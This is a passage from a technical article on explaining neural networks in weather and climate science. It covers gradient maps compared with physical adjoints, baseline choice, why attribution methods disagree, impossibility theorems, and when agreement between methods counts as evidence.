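A simple function shows how an accurate model can have the wrong sensitivities. Suppose that the true relationship is $y = x$ and that a model has learned

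$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The model is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which varies between −9 and 11, while the true slope is always 1. At some points a gradient map would correctly show that raising the input lowers the model's output, even though raising the input raises the real outcome.

Part of the contrast between the wings and the crossing region may come from how the scores were compared. Higgs and colleagues compared the directions of two sets of scores, and a few large scores dominate such a comparison. Near the crossing region, where one direction of growth is much stronger than the others, a network can match the reference well by getting that direction right. On the wings, an error of the same size may change the direction of the whole set of scores. Even so, the result is a clear warning against treating forecast accuracy as proof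 that a model has learned the right physics.

The researchers call the Lorenz system a best case because they could calculate the exact references, test every combination of its three inputs and map all the states it visits. Nobody can do this for the atmosphere, where a forecast may start from millions of numbers and the climate is changing. It is still unknown whether large weather models also have their least realistic explanations where they forecast best.

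### Running a weather model backwards

Meteorologists can get an approximate version of the first reference from real weather models. They can approximate a physics-based model with a tangent-linear model, which is linear and holds for small changes around a particular forecast. It takes a small change in the starting conditions and gives the resulting change in the forecast. To find what a storm depends on, they would have to run it once for every input.

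An adjoint model does the calculation in reverse. It starts from a single quantity, such as the strength of the wind in one region, and works back to the sensitivity of that quantity to every input in one run. If $g$ is the quantity, $y$ the forecast and $x$ the starting conditions, the adjoint computes

$$\nabla_x g = J^{\mathsf{T}}\,\nabla_y g$$

where $J$ is the tangent-linear model written as a table of numbers and $J^{\mathsf{T}}$ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. Forecasters have long used adjoints to trace errors back to the starting conditions and to decide where extra observations would help most. Since a network's gradient is the same kind of quantity, researchers can compare a gradient map of a weather network directly with a physical adjoint.

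*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Xynthia, a cyclone that struck western Europe in February 2010. In 36-hour forecasts, the sensitivities of an AI model and a physical adjoint had very similar structures, though the AI model's were smoother. According to Higgs and colleagues, both the model and the adjoint traced the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay to the same narrow filament of moisture in an atmospheric river. Changing the starting conditions based on each set of sensitivities also had similar effects on the storm.

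This is much stronger evidence than a meteorologist's opinion that the filament looks right, because the adjoint could have highlighted something else. But the evidence comes from only one storm, one network and one lead time.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2026) got a less reassuring result from two other models: GraphCast, a neural network for weather forecasting, and NeuralGCM, which combines learned components with a conventional physical core. As Higgs and colleagues describe it, the study compared both models' sensitivities with those of a conventional weather model. GraphCast stayed sensitive to the spot where the researchers had made a change, although the influence should have moved with the flow. Its sensitivities also lacked the upstream pattern expected from physics, and it overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold. NeuralGCM's sensitivities were noisy from one height to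 the next.

The gradients in that study were numerically exact, so they correctly described how each model's output would respond to a small change, but that response was physically wrong. A scientist who blamed the explanation method and tried another would be discarding accurate evidence of a fault in the model. Forecasters use sensitivities to correct the starting conditions when new observations arrive, so a model that is sensitive to the wrong place could lead them to correct the wrong place.

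Networks without a physical model to compare with can be tested less directly. In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) studied a network that forecasts directly from weather observations, using a standard diagnostic that measures how sensitive a forecast is to individual observations. Higgs and colleagues report that the resulting patterns were physically coherent and the ranking of observation types was sensible. This is encouraging, but "sensible" is an expert's judgement, and there was no independent calculation to check it against.

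A physical adjoint can also be wrong, because it inherits the errors of its weather model and holds only for small changes. A mismatch therefore doesn't necessarily mean the network is wrong. The evidence against the network is strongest when it breaks a rule that doesn't depend on the details of the weather model, such as the rule that weather influences travel with the flow.

### When a surprise might be a discovery

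Scientists also need to know when a map that disagrees with accepted physics might be right. Climate researchers faced this question with maps of how surface temperature affects the energy that the Earth sends back to space. A commonly used equation for this response is

$$R = \lambda\,\Delta T$$

where $R$ is the change in radiation, $\Delta T$ is the change in global average temperature, and $\lambda$ is a single number. The equation implies that a degree of global warming always has the same effect, wherever on Earth the warming is strongest.

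In *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained on Internal Variability Predict Forced Response*, Rugenstein, Van Loon and Barnes (2025) trained a network to use maps of surface temperature in climate models to predict the radiation. It learned only from natural fluctuations, yet could predict the radiation under strong climate change. Explanation maps showed that it relied on physically meaningful regions, but at much smaller scales than researchers had assumed. Rugenstein (2024) reported in an earlier conference abstract, *The pattern effect*, that these predictions worked only if the effect of warming could itself change as the climate warmed, which a fixed $\lambda$ rules out.

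Climate scientists had known for about a decade that the location of warming matters. Warming in the western Pacific tends to increase low cloud elsewhere and so cools the planet, while warming in the southeastern Pacific tends to thin the cloud there. The fine detail in the maps was surprising, and there was good reason to be suspicious of it. The study's data files show that the maps are gradients, so some of the detail could be gradient noise. A network can also predict well with the wrong slopes, as in the sine function example.

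*Quantifying the radiative response to surface temperature variability* (2025) describes experiments that help separate these possibilities. The usual physical reference comes from warming one patch of ocean at a time in a climate model and measuring the effect on global radiation. The patches are tens of degrees wide, and the resulting map is smooth. A network trained on natural fluctuations in the same climate model gave a much more detailed map, including a band along the equator, from the eastern to the central Pacific, where warming appeared to amplify itself. The patch experiments showed no such band.

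The researchers first gave the trained network the same large patches they had used in the climate model. The band and most of the fine detail disappeared, and the network's map resembled the physical one. Much of the apparent disagreement had therefore come from comparing the effect of warming a single grid point with that of warming a large area. As with the Lorenz system, the explanation and the reference had to measure the same thing for the comparison to be fair.

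They then repeated the physical experiment with smaller patches in the equatorial Pacific, and finer detail appeared in the climate model too. The self-amplifying region reached farther into the central Pacific, and the western Pacific became less uniform. A scientist who had trusted the older, smoother map would have dismissed some of this detail as noise.

The support is only partial, because the new physical map was still smoother than the gradient map, which leaves the finest details unconfirmed, and the experiment covered one strip of ocean in one climate model. Using smaller patches can also make the results harder to interpret, because the effects of warming and cooling a patch are then further from being opposite.

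The same study gives a reason not to judge these maps by how physical they look. It compared several methods for estimating them, and the methods explained between 50% and 80% of the year-to-year variation in radiation. The two whose maps had the clearest physical features, one of them the patch experiment, predicted worst, while an ordinary regression with a mostly noisy map explained 76%. The neural network was among the best at predicting these natural fluctuations, but it still badly underestimated the response when the researchers quadrupled the carbon dioxide. They had trained it on about 1,000 simulated years, roughly a tenth of the data in the original study by Rugenstein and colleagues. For this climate model, a single value of $\lambda$ with no map came closer to that response than any of the more elaborate methods.

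A scientist can test whether a surprising patch is a discovery by turning it into a prediction about the physical system and checking that prediction without the network. If warming that patch in a climate model changes the radiation as the map implies, the patch is unlikely to be an artefact. If it doesn't, and the experiment measures the same quantity the map shows, the scientist should suspect the network or the explanation method.

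Such a test can confirm that the network learned how the climate model behaves, but the real ocean may behave differently. Scientists can't check this by warming a chosen patch of the Pacific, and reliable satellite measurements of the Earth's energy balance go back only to 2001.

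## Why do different methods explain the same prediction differently?

The two radiation maps disagreed largely because one showed the effect of warming a single grid point and the other the effect of warming a large area. Methods that explain the same network often disagree for a similar reason. A function small enough to work out by hand shows how:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$$

At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ the output is 5. The usual methods give these scores:

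| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 5 | 1 | – |
| Input×Gradient | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gradient is $2 + x_2 = 5$ for the first input and $x_1 = 1$ for the second. It measures the effect of a small change in each input, so raising $x_1$ by 0.01 adds 0.05 to the output, and raising $x_2$ by the same amount adds 0.01.

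Input×Gradient multiplies these slopes by the input values, 1 and 3. For this function, each result is how much the output would fall if that input were set to zero and the other stayed the same. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 3. These add up to 8, which is more than the output of 5, because the product $x_1x_2$, worth 3, disappears in both cases and is counted twice.

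Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The slope for $x_1$ rises steadily from 2 to 5 along this line, averaging 3.5 over a distance of 1, so $x_1$ gets 3.5. The slope for $x_2$ rises from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5 over a distance of 3, so $x_2$ gets 1.5. Shapley values give the same numbers by averaging over the order in which the inputs are added. Adding $x_1$ raises the output by 2 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, an average of 3.5. Adding $x_2$ raises the output by 0 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, an average of 1.5. Both methods explain why the output is 5 and not 0, and both split the product equally between the two inputs. They disagree in other cases, such as the earlier rule "take the smaller of two inputs".

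With the baseline (1, 0), the output starts at 2, so there are only 3 units to explain. The first input equals its baseline value, so it gets no credit. If $x_1$ stands for an ocean that was already warm last month and $x_2$ for a wind that has just picked up, a forecaster may well prefer this explanation.

All five rows are correct, but $x_1$ is the more important input in the first four and $x_2$ is in the last. An analyst who believes that $x_1$ matters more can therefore find a respectable method that supports that belief, and so can a colleague who believes that $x_2$ does.

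### One temperature, four baselines

Even a linear model needs a baseline. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, most people would credit input $i$ with $w_i x_i$, but this quietly assumes a baseline of zero. The general answer is

$$A_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

and it changes with every choice of $x'$. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, use this formula to argue that the ambiguity belongs to the task of attribution and would remain if neural networks were perfectly transparent.

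They then demonstrated it on maps of annual surface temperature from 80 simulations of 1850 to 2100, all run with the same climate model. They trained a small network to estimate each year's global temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations, from just one simulation's map for that year. Averaging removes natural swings such as El Niño, so the network had to detect the warming caused by outside influences, mainly greenhouse gases. Its typical error was 0.07°C.

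For a simulated map of 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C, almost exactly right. The researchers explained this one number with four baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions that stand out |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
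| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Much of the deep tropics is prominent only with the first baseline. The Himalayas are prominent with the second and fourth but not the first. The 1850–1880 baseline is the one to use for finding where the network detects the signal of global warming. The zero baseline mostly shows that the Earth is above freezing because the low latitudes hold so much heat. Zero is a very common choice, but it is the hardest of the four to defend. The training data included no uniformly freezing planet, so the network's output for one is an extrapolation.

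The choice of baseline affected the maps far more here than the choice of method. Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, probably because the network was small and the task nearly linear. An analyst who used a zero baseline for one method and an 1850–1880 baseline for the other would have seen a large disagreement and might have attributed it to the methods.

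Some of the maps would also surprise a climate scientist, because the high latitudes warm strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but contribute very little to the explanation. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary too much naturally to be a good indicator of the global trend. If this is right, a reader who rejected the maps because the fastest-warming regions were not the brightest would be rejecting a sensible prediction strategy.

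Baselines need less attention when a network sorts cases into classes, because the classes can be compared with each other ("circles as opposed to squares"). A network that outputs a temperature has no classes to compare, so Higgs and colleagues advise Earth scientists to choose the baseline deliberately and not to assume that practices from image classification will work for them.

### Interactions and dependence

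In the worked function, the product $x_1x_2$ depends on both inputs, and methods differ in how they assign it to them. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, sort methods by this choice. A pure effect is an input's effect when every other input is absent. A full effect is the change in the output when only that input is removed. A partial effect, such as a Shapley value, lies between the two and gives each input a share of the interactions it takes part in.

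| Effect, baseline (0, 0) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total | Times the product counts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pure | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Full | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods remove inputs in the same way, any difference between their scores comes entirely from interactions between the inputs, so the scores are identical if the inputs don't interact.

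The other source of disagreement is dependence between inputs, which matters because a method that removes an input has to replace it with something. Marginal masking draws the replacement from the whole dataset, whatever the remaining inputs are. Conditional masking draws it only from cases that resemble the remaining inputs. Suppose a method keeps a warm eastern Pacific and removes the central Pacific. Marginal masking may fill the gap with a cold La Niña value and run the network on an ocean state that could never occur. Conditional masking fills it with a warm value, but the explanation then credits the eastern Pacific for what it reveals about the central Pacific, even if the network doesn't use the eastern Pacific at all.

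Herbinger and colleagues illustrate both sources with one function:

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

Here $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $x_1$ follows a bell curve centred on zero, and $x_4$ follows a bell curve centred on the value of $x_3$. The pure effect of $x_1$ is zero because the positive and negative values of $x_2$ cancel out, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. For $x_4$, marginal masking gives $2x_4$. Conditional masking adds the expected value of $x_3$ given $x_4$, which is about 0.76 when $x_4 = 1$, so the score is 2.76 instead of 2.

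Herbinger and colleagues propose dividing the data into regions where the methods agree. Where $x_2 = 1$, the first term is just $3x_1$, so the pure and full effects coincide. Where $x_3 = 1$, $x_4$ gives no further information about $x_3$, so the two kinds of masking coincide. They wrote a program to search for such splits and tried it on hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., where demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For one type of model, a single split cut the disagreement between full and pure effects to 30% of its original size, and three levels of splitting cut it to 4%. The disagreement between conditional and marginal effects fell to 11%.

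The methods stayed the same, but the question narrowed from "what does the hour do?" to "what does the hour do on a working day?", which has a less ambiguous answer. Splitting works best when effects change abruptly. Where they change smoothly, as they often do in the atmosphere, the program may need so many regions that the result is hard to interpret. The scheme also counts only differences in masking or in the treatment of interactions as disagreement, so it leaves out gradients, calculation errors and differences between networks.

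### When equally accurate models differ

Dependence between inputs can also produce different maps by changing what a network learns. Suppose two neighbouring patches of ocean always have the same temperature anomaly, $T$, and the correct forecast is also $T$. A model can then use any weights that add up to one:

$$f(T_1, T_2) = w\,T_1 + (1 - w)\,T_2$$

With $w = 1$, Input×Gradient attributes the forecast entirely to the first patch. With $w = 0.5$, it attributes the forecast equally to both patches, and with $w = 3$, the second patch appears to count strongly against the forecast. These models all make the same predictions whenever the patches have equal temperatures, so no test on such data could distinguish them.

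Different types of model tend to weight the two patches differently. A linear model with a penalty on the squares of its weights will give each patch a weight of one half, because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is smaller than $1^2 + 0^2$. A decision tree uses one input at each branch and may never use the second patch. An analyst could explain both models perfectly and get two different maps, even though the forecasts are equally good.

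In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) measured how large this effect can be among networks of the same type. They generated artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, using the correlations found in real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so the correct attribution for a cell was the value of its function. They made nine versions of the data with progressively stronger correlations, and drew training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million maps from each. On each of the 36 training sets, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

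Contrary to what Krell and colleagues expected, stronger correlations did not make the explanations less accurate on average. With 1,000 training maps, the average match between the Input×Gradient scores and the correct attribution at first improved, probably because more uniform maps made the task easier. But the spread widened considerably, with a sharp increase at the sixth of the nine correlation levels, as some explanations moved closer to the correct answer and others moved much further away. SHAP behaved similarly. With 1 million maps, the networks learned nearly the intended function, and their explanations agreed closely however strong the correlations were. Real climate records are much closer in size to the smaller training set.

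Krell and colleagues give two reasons to think that the maps differed mostly because the networks had learned different functions, not because the explanation methods break down when inputs are correlated. First, their tests of faithfulness, which replace some of the inputs and check whether the output changes as the scores imply, gave similar results at all levels of correlation. Second, they ran SHAP on square blocks of cells and compared the results with sums of the single-cell scores. The two were nearly identical, but should have differed if correlations within a block had distorted the SHAP scores.

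Grouping cells also made the networks' maps more alike. Most of the gain came from going from single cells to two-by-two blocks, which suggests that the networks differed mainly in which of several neighbouring cells they used. In the example with two patches, grouping helps because the scores add up to $T$ whatever $w$ is. But in an earlier study of a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and colleagues found that grouping the inputs at different scales could give opposite accounts of what the model was doing.

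In statistics, a Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform almost equally well but use different relationships. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In a tutorial for atmospheric scientists cited by Krell and colleagues, Flora and colleagues (2024) conclude that an explanation valid for only one model in the set may help to debug that model but can mislead people about nature. The benchmark is also limited because its target had no interactions between cells, its networks were not the convolutional kind common in image analysis, and it strengthened all the correlations together.

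### What data scientists do about it

Practitioners who run several methods on one prediction face all these causes at once. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the results disagreed. The researchers recruited through companies' explainable-AI groups and mailing lists, so these data scientists had probably thought about the problem more than most.

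Nearly all of them (24 of 25) said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable. They looked at which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts an input only if it also has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if it has both. The remaining two compare the order of a chosen set of inputs. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Rank correlation is

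$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$.

Suppose one method ranks the tropical Pacific first, the Indian Ocean second and the North Atlantic third, with a negative score for the Atlantic. Another method swaps the last two and gives all three positive scores. With $k = 3$, feature agreement is 1, sign agreement and pairwise agreement are 2/3, rank correlation is 0.5, and rank agreement and signed rank agreement are 1/3. Because these scores differ so much, a claim that two maps "largely agree" means little unless the analyst names the measure.

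Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: the gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, KernelSHAP and LIME. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near one input. The data included records of criminal defendants and loan applicants, news sentences, and photographs.

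One network classified defendants as low or high risk from seven facts about them. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to order the facts in opposite ways. Feature agreement was higher, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven facts, so even two random lists would share 71% of their entries on average and always at least 60%. On the news sentences, where the researchers compared the top 11 words, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

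Which methods agree is more informative than how much they agree on average. On the defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Input×Gradient with Integrated Gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was consistently weaker. Higgs and colleagues found the same division between sensitivity and attribution with the Lorenz system. Even in a linear model, the gradient ranks inputs by $w_i$ and Input×Gradient ranks them by $w_i x_i$, and the two rankings can differ on any case. Some of the disagreement is therefore not due to the complexity of neural networks.

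The size of the units mattered too. On photographs divided into whole objects or regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001. The two comparisons used different methods, so unit size can't explain the whole gap, but the contrast fits what Krell and colleagues found with blocks of ocean.

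In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, looked at five pairs of explanations that the researchers had chosen because they conflicted. Participants who saw a disagreement said which explanation they would rely on, or that it depended, and why. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was offered and Input×Gradient only 7%. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another 32% were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better. One participant wrote that it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables.

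The researchers also asked how people settled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who said they had encountered disagreements, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way of deciding. Only two mentioned measuring how well the explanations fitted the model. The often-quoted figure of 86% comes from adding the first two groups, 12 of 14 people. Krishna and colleagues describe it in their introduction as a share of the study's participants, which makes the sample sound larger.

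"It depends" may have been the best answer the participants could give, because nobody told them what the explanation was for, and without a purpose there is no reason to prefer a gradient to a Shapley value. But choosing by intuition introduces the same bias as keeping the map that matches what the textbook says.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

One participant preferred Integrated Gradients to SmoothGrad because its axioms made it "more rigorous". *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method can satisfy attractive axioms and still be useless for a particular question. The question in the paper is how a model's output responds when one input changes by a limited amount from its current value. For example, a doctor might ask whether slightly lower blood pressure would reduce a patient's predicted risk.

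The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Now suppose an analyst wants to distinguish two possible behaviours near the current input, such as rising and falling, and uses any rule at all that depends only on the scores. Let $a$ be the probability of a correct answer for the rising model on which the rule does worst, and $b$ the same for falling models. Then

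$$a + b \le 1$$

A coin toss gives $a = b = 0.5$ and does just as well. The result requires two conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of values the analyst is asking about, and the possible models must include ones that behave as specified within that range and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

A model with one input shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the current input 1, and compare

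$$f_A(t) = t \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_B(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & \text{if } t \le 0.5 \\ 2 - t & \text{if } t > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. Yet raising the input slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The score depends on the model's behavior all the way from the baseline to the input, while the question is only about its behavior near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair can always be built, and that every complete and linear method fails on the same pair. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can therefore agree perfectly without showing whether a slight increase in the input would raise or lower the output.

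A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also tested networks trained on eight ordinary datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

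The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which is completely reliable for sufficiently small changes, or to linear models, which most methods describe correctly. It also doesn't rule out that knowledge about the data or the training could make an attribution method reliable. Nor does it affect the question attribution was built to answer, which is how to share out the difference from a baseline. Krell and colleagues make this point in defence of their own benchmark. However, their summary of the theorem lists Input×Gradient among the methods it covers, and Input×Gradient isn't complete, as the total of 8 in the worked function shows.

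An analyst can also skip attribution and run the model repeatedly with altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the output can't change too steeply, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to find out, with over 90% reliability, whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a prediction. That is feasible, but testing every combination of cells on an ocean map would take too many runs.

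*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result. It shows that one score per input can fail even for very simple functions of a single group of correlated inputs, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' result requires models that can take many shapes. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scores for groups can succeed where single scores fail. In the worked function, the 3 units from the product belong to $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, and any division between them is a convention.

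### Which disagreements are errors?

If two runs of the same method give different results for the same network, input and baseline, at least one result is inaccurate. Krell and colleagues found that SHAP's maps changed from run to run with 1,000 or 5,000 evaluations of the network and became stable at 10,000. An analyst who stopped at 1,000 could mistake sampling noise for a disagreement with another method.

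Integrated Gradients has a similar weakness, because software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. In the formula that Mamalakis and colleagues give, each step uses the gradient at its far end. For the worked function with a zero baseline, one step gives scores of 5 and 3, the same as Input×Gradient. Ten steps give 3.65 and 1.65, which add up to 5.3 instead of 5. Completeness helps detect this error, since a wrong total means the calculation used too few steps.

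A method can also fail at the task the analyst uses it for. The version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions can't show which inputs lowered an output, so if a study needs the signs, this version is at fault when it disagrees with Integrated Gradients about them. Higgs and colleagues advise against using such rules when the predicted quantity can be positive or negative. But a poor benchmark score isn't always a fault. In the earlier benchmark that Krell and colleagues built on, the gradient had practically no correlation with the correct attribution, but the gradient measures sensitivity, which is a different quantity.

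Most of the other disagreements arise because the explanations correctly measure different things. The gradient and Integrated Gradients can both be right about the same forecast, as can two maps with different baselines, or two methods that divide an interaction differently. Readers go wrong when they assume the explanations measure the same thing and look for the best one, or average them into a map that measures none of those things.

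Maps from two equally accurate networks can differ even if each map correctly describes its own network. If one network relies on the Indian Ocean and the other on the Pacific, a scientist who has trained only the first has no good grounds for claiming that the Indian Ocean drives the outcome.

Scientists can't settle most of these cases with physical knowledge. It may help them decide which question to ask, such as what made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century, and they can then choose a baseline that fits the question. A scientist who instead computes several maps and keeps the most familiar one is choosing the question based on the answer they expect.

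## When does agreement between methods count as evidence?

An analyst can run several methods and trust only what they have in common, rather than choosing a favourite map. Every method makes mistakes, but methods that make different mistakes are unlikely to highlight the same wrong region. If they all highlight one region, the most likely explanation is that the network uses it.

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) developed this argument in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. He called a result robust if people can reach it in several independent ways, and gave an example of agreement that only looked robust. Biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others, and nearly all the models implied that it should rarely matter. But when Michael Wade tested group selection in flour beetles, it had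 strong effects. The models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement provided little more evidence than a single model's result.

Climate models also share simplifications. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker concluded that when today's models make the same prediction about future climate, the usual arguments don't show that the prediction is likely to be true, or even that scientists should be much more confident in it.

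Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) gives a more practical account of what makes methods different enough. A new method is useful if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. When Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Seeing powdered rock jiggle the same way ruled this out, which looking at more kinds of pollen couldn't do. Similarly, if the tropical Pacific is bright on an Input×Gradient map, a rival explanation is that the region simply has large anomalies. A second method that also multiplies by the anomaly can't rule this out, even if it has a different name and uses different software.

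Jacob Stegenga (2009) points out in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that different kinds of evidence often disagree, and an argument from agreement doesn't help when they do. Most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had faced such disagreement.

### What three methods are worth

Suppose that each method highlights a region with probability 0.8 if the network uses it and 0.4 if it doesn't, and that the analyst starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. One method that highlights the region raises belief that the network uses it to

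$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.67$$

If three independent methods all highlight it, belief rises to

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.4^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.576} \approx 0.89$$

Methods are independent here if their mistakes are unrelated. That is, once we know whether the network uses the region, knowing one method's result doesn't help us predict the others' results. Good independent methods should still often agree, because they are often right.

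If three methods always give the same result, the second and third add nothing and belief stays at 0.67. Real methods probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose they share a single result half the time and are independent otherwise. The probability that all three highlight the region is then

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8^3 = 0.656$$

if the network uses it, and

$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.4^3 = 0.232$$

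if it doesn't. Belief rises to 0.656/0.888, or about 0.74, so more than half of the benefit of the two extra methods has gone.

Adding more methods of this kind doesn't restore the lost confidence. If ten of them all highlighted the region, belief that the network uses it would be only 0.69, lower than with three. Ten independent methods would rarely all agree, even when the network does use the region, so complete agreement is mostly evidence that the methods shared one result.

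Disagreement can be as informative as agreement. If two of three independent methods highlight the region and the third doesn't, belief is 0.57, which is lower than after a single favourable map. An analyst who drops the third method as an outlier therefore omits the most important result.

### How several methods can feed the bias

Now suppose that an analyst expects the network to use the region, runs five independent methods and reports whichever map fits. Even if the network ignores the region, at least one of the five will highlight it with probability

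$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

If the network does use the region, the probability of getting a fitting map is 0.9997. Such a map is almost certain either way, so a reader who knows how the analyst chose it should raise their belief that the network uses the region only from 0.50 to 0.52. A reader who thinks the analyst ran just one method will raise it to 0.67.

Agreement is more valuable when the methods are independent, but independence also gives an analyst more varied maps to choose from, so one is more likely to fit what they expect. If the five methods always gave the same result, a fitting map would turn up only 40% of the time when the network ignored the region.

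Reporting all five results solves the problem, as the next table shows.

| Methods that highlight the region | Probability if the network uses it | Probability if it doesn't | Belief that the network uses it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 33% | 1% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 41% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 20% | 23% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 5% | 35% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 26% | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.03% | 8% | 0.004 |

The row for three methods shows why a majority vote can mislead. Exactly three of the five methods are slightly more likely to highlight a region if the network ignores it than if the network uses it, because each method highlights unused regions 40% of the time.

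An analyst could also run five methods, find three that fit their expectation and report that "three independent methods agree". A reader who accepts this would put the probability that the network uses the region at 0.89. But at least three of the five methods would fit 94% of the time if the network uses the region and 32% of the time if it doesn't, so the probability should be 0.75. Asking for several methods protects against bias only if the analyst also reports how many they tried.

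### Three methods and a map of rainfall

A prominent study of rainfall shows how hard it is to judge independence in practice. In *Anthropogenic fingerprints in daily precipitation revealed by deep learning*, Ham, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate a year's global average temperature from a single day's rainfall map. The training maps came from 80 simulations with one climate model. They then gave the network rainfall records for 1980 to 2020. For the two datasets that covered the whole period, the yearly averages of its estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with the observed temperatures.

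Ham and colleagues used occlusion to find out which regions mattered, replacing blocks of 7 by 7 grid cells with zeros, which stand for normal rainfall. They did this for every day and mapped the trend in the scores over the 41 years. The hotspots included the northern tropical eastern Pacific, northern South America, the North Pacific, the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. They report that the same hotspots appeared when they used a smaller block, and when they used SHAP or Integrated Gradients instead of occlusion.

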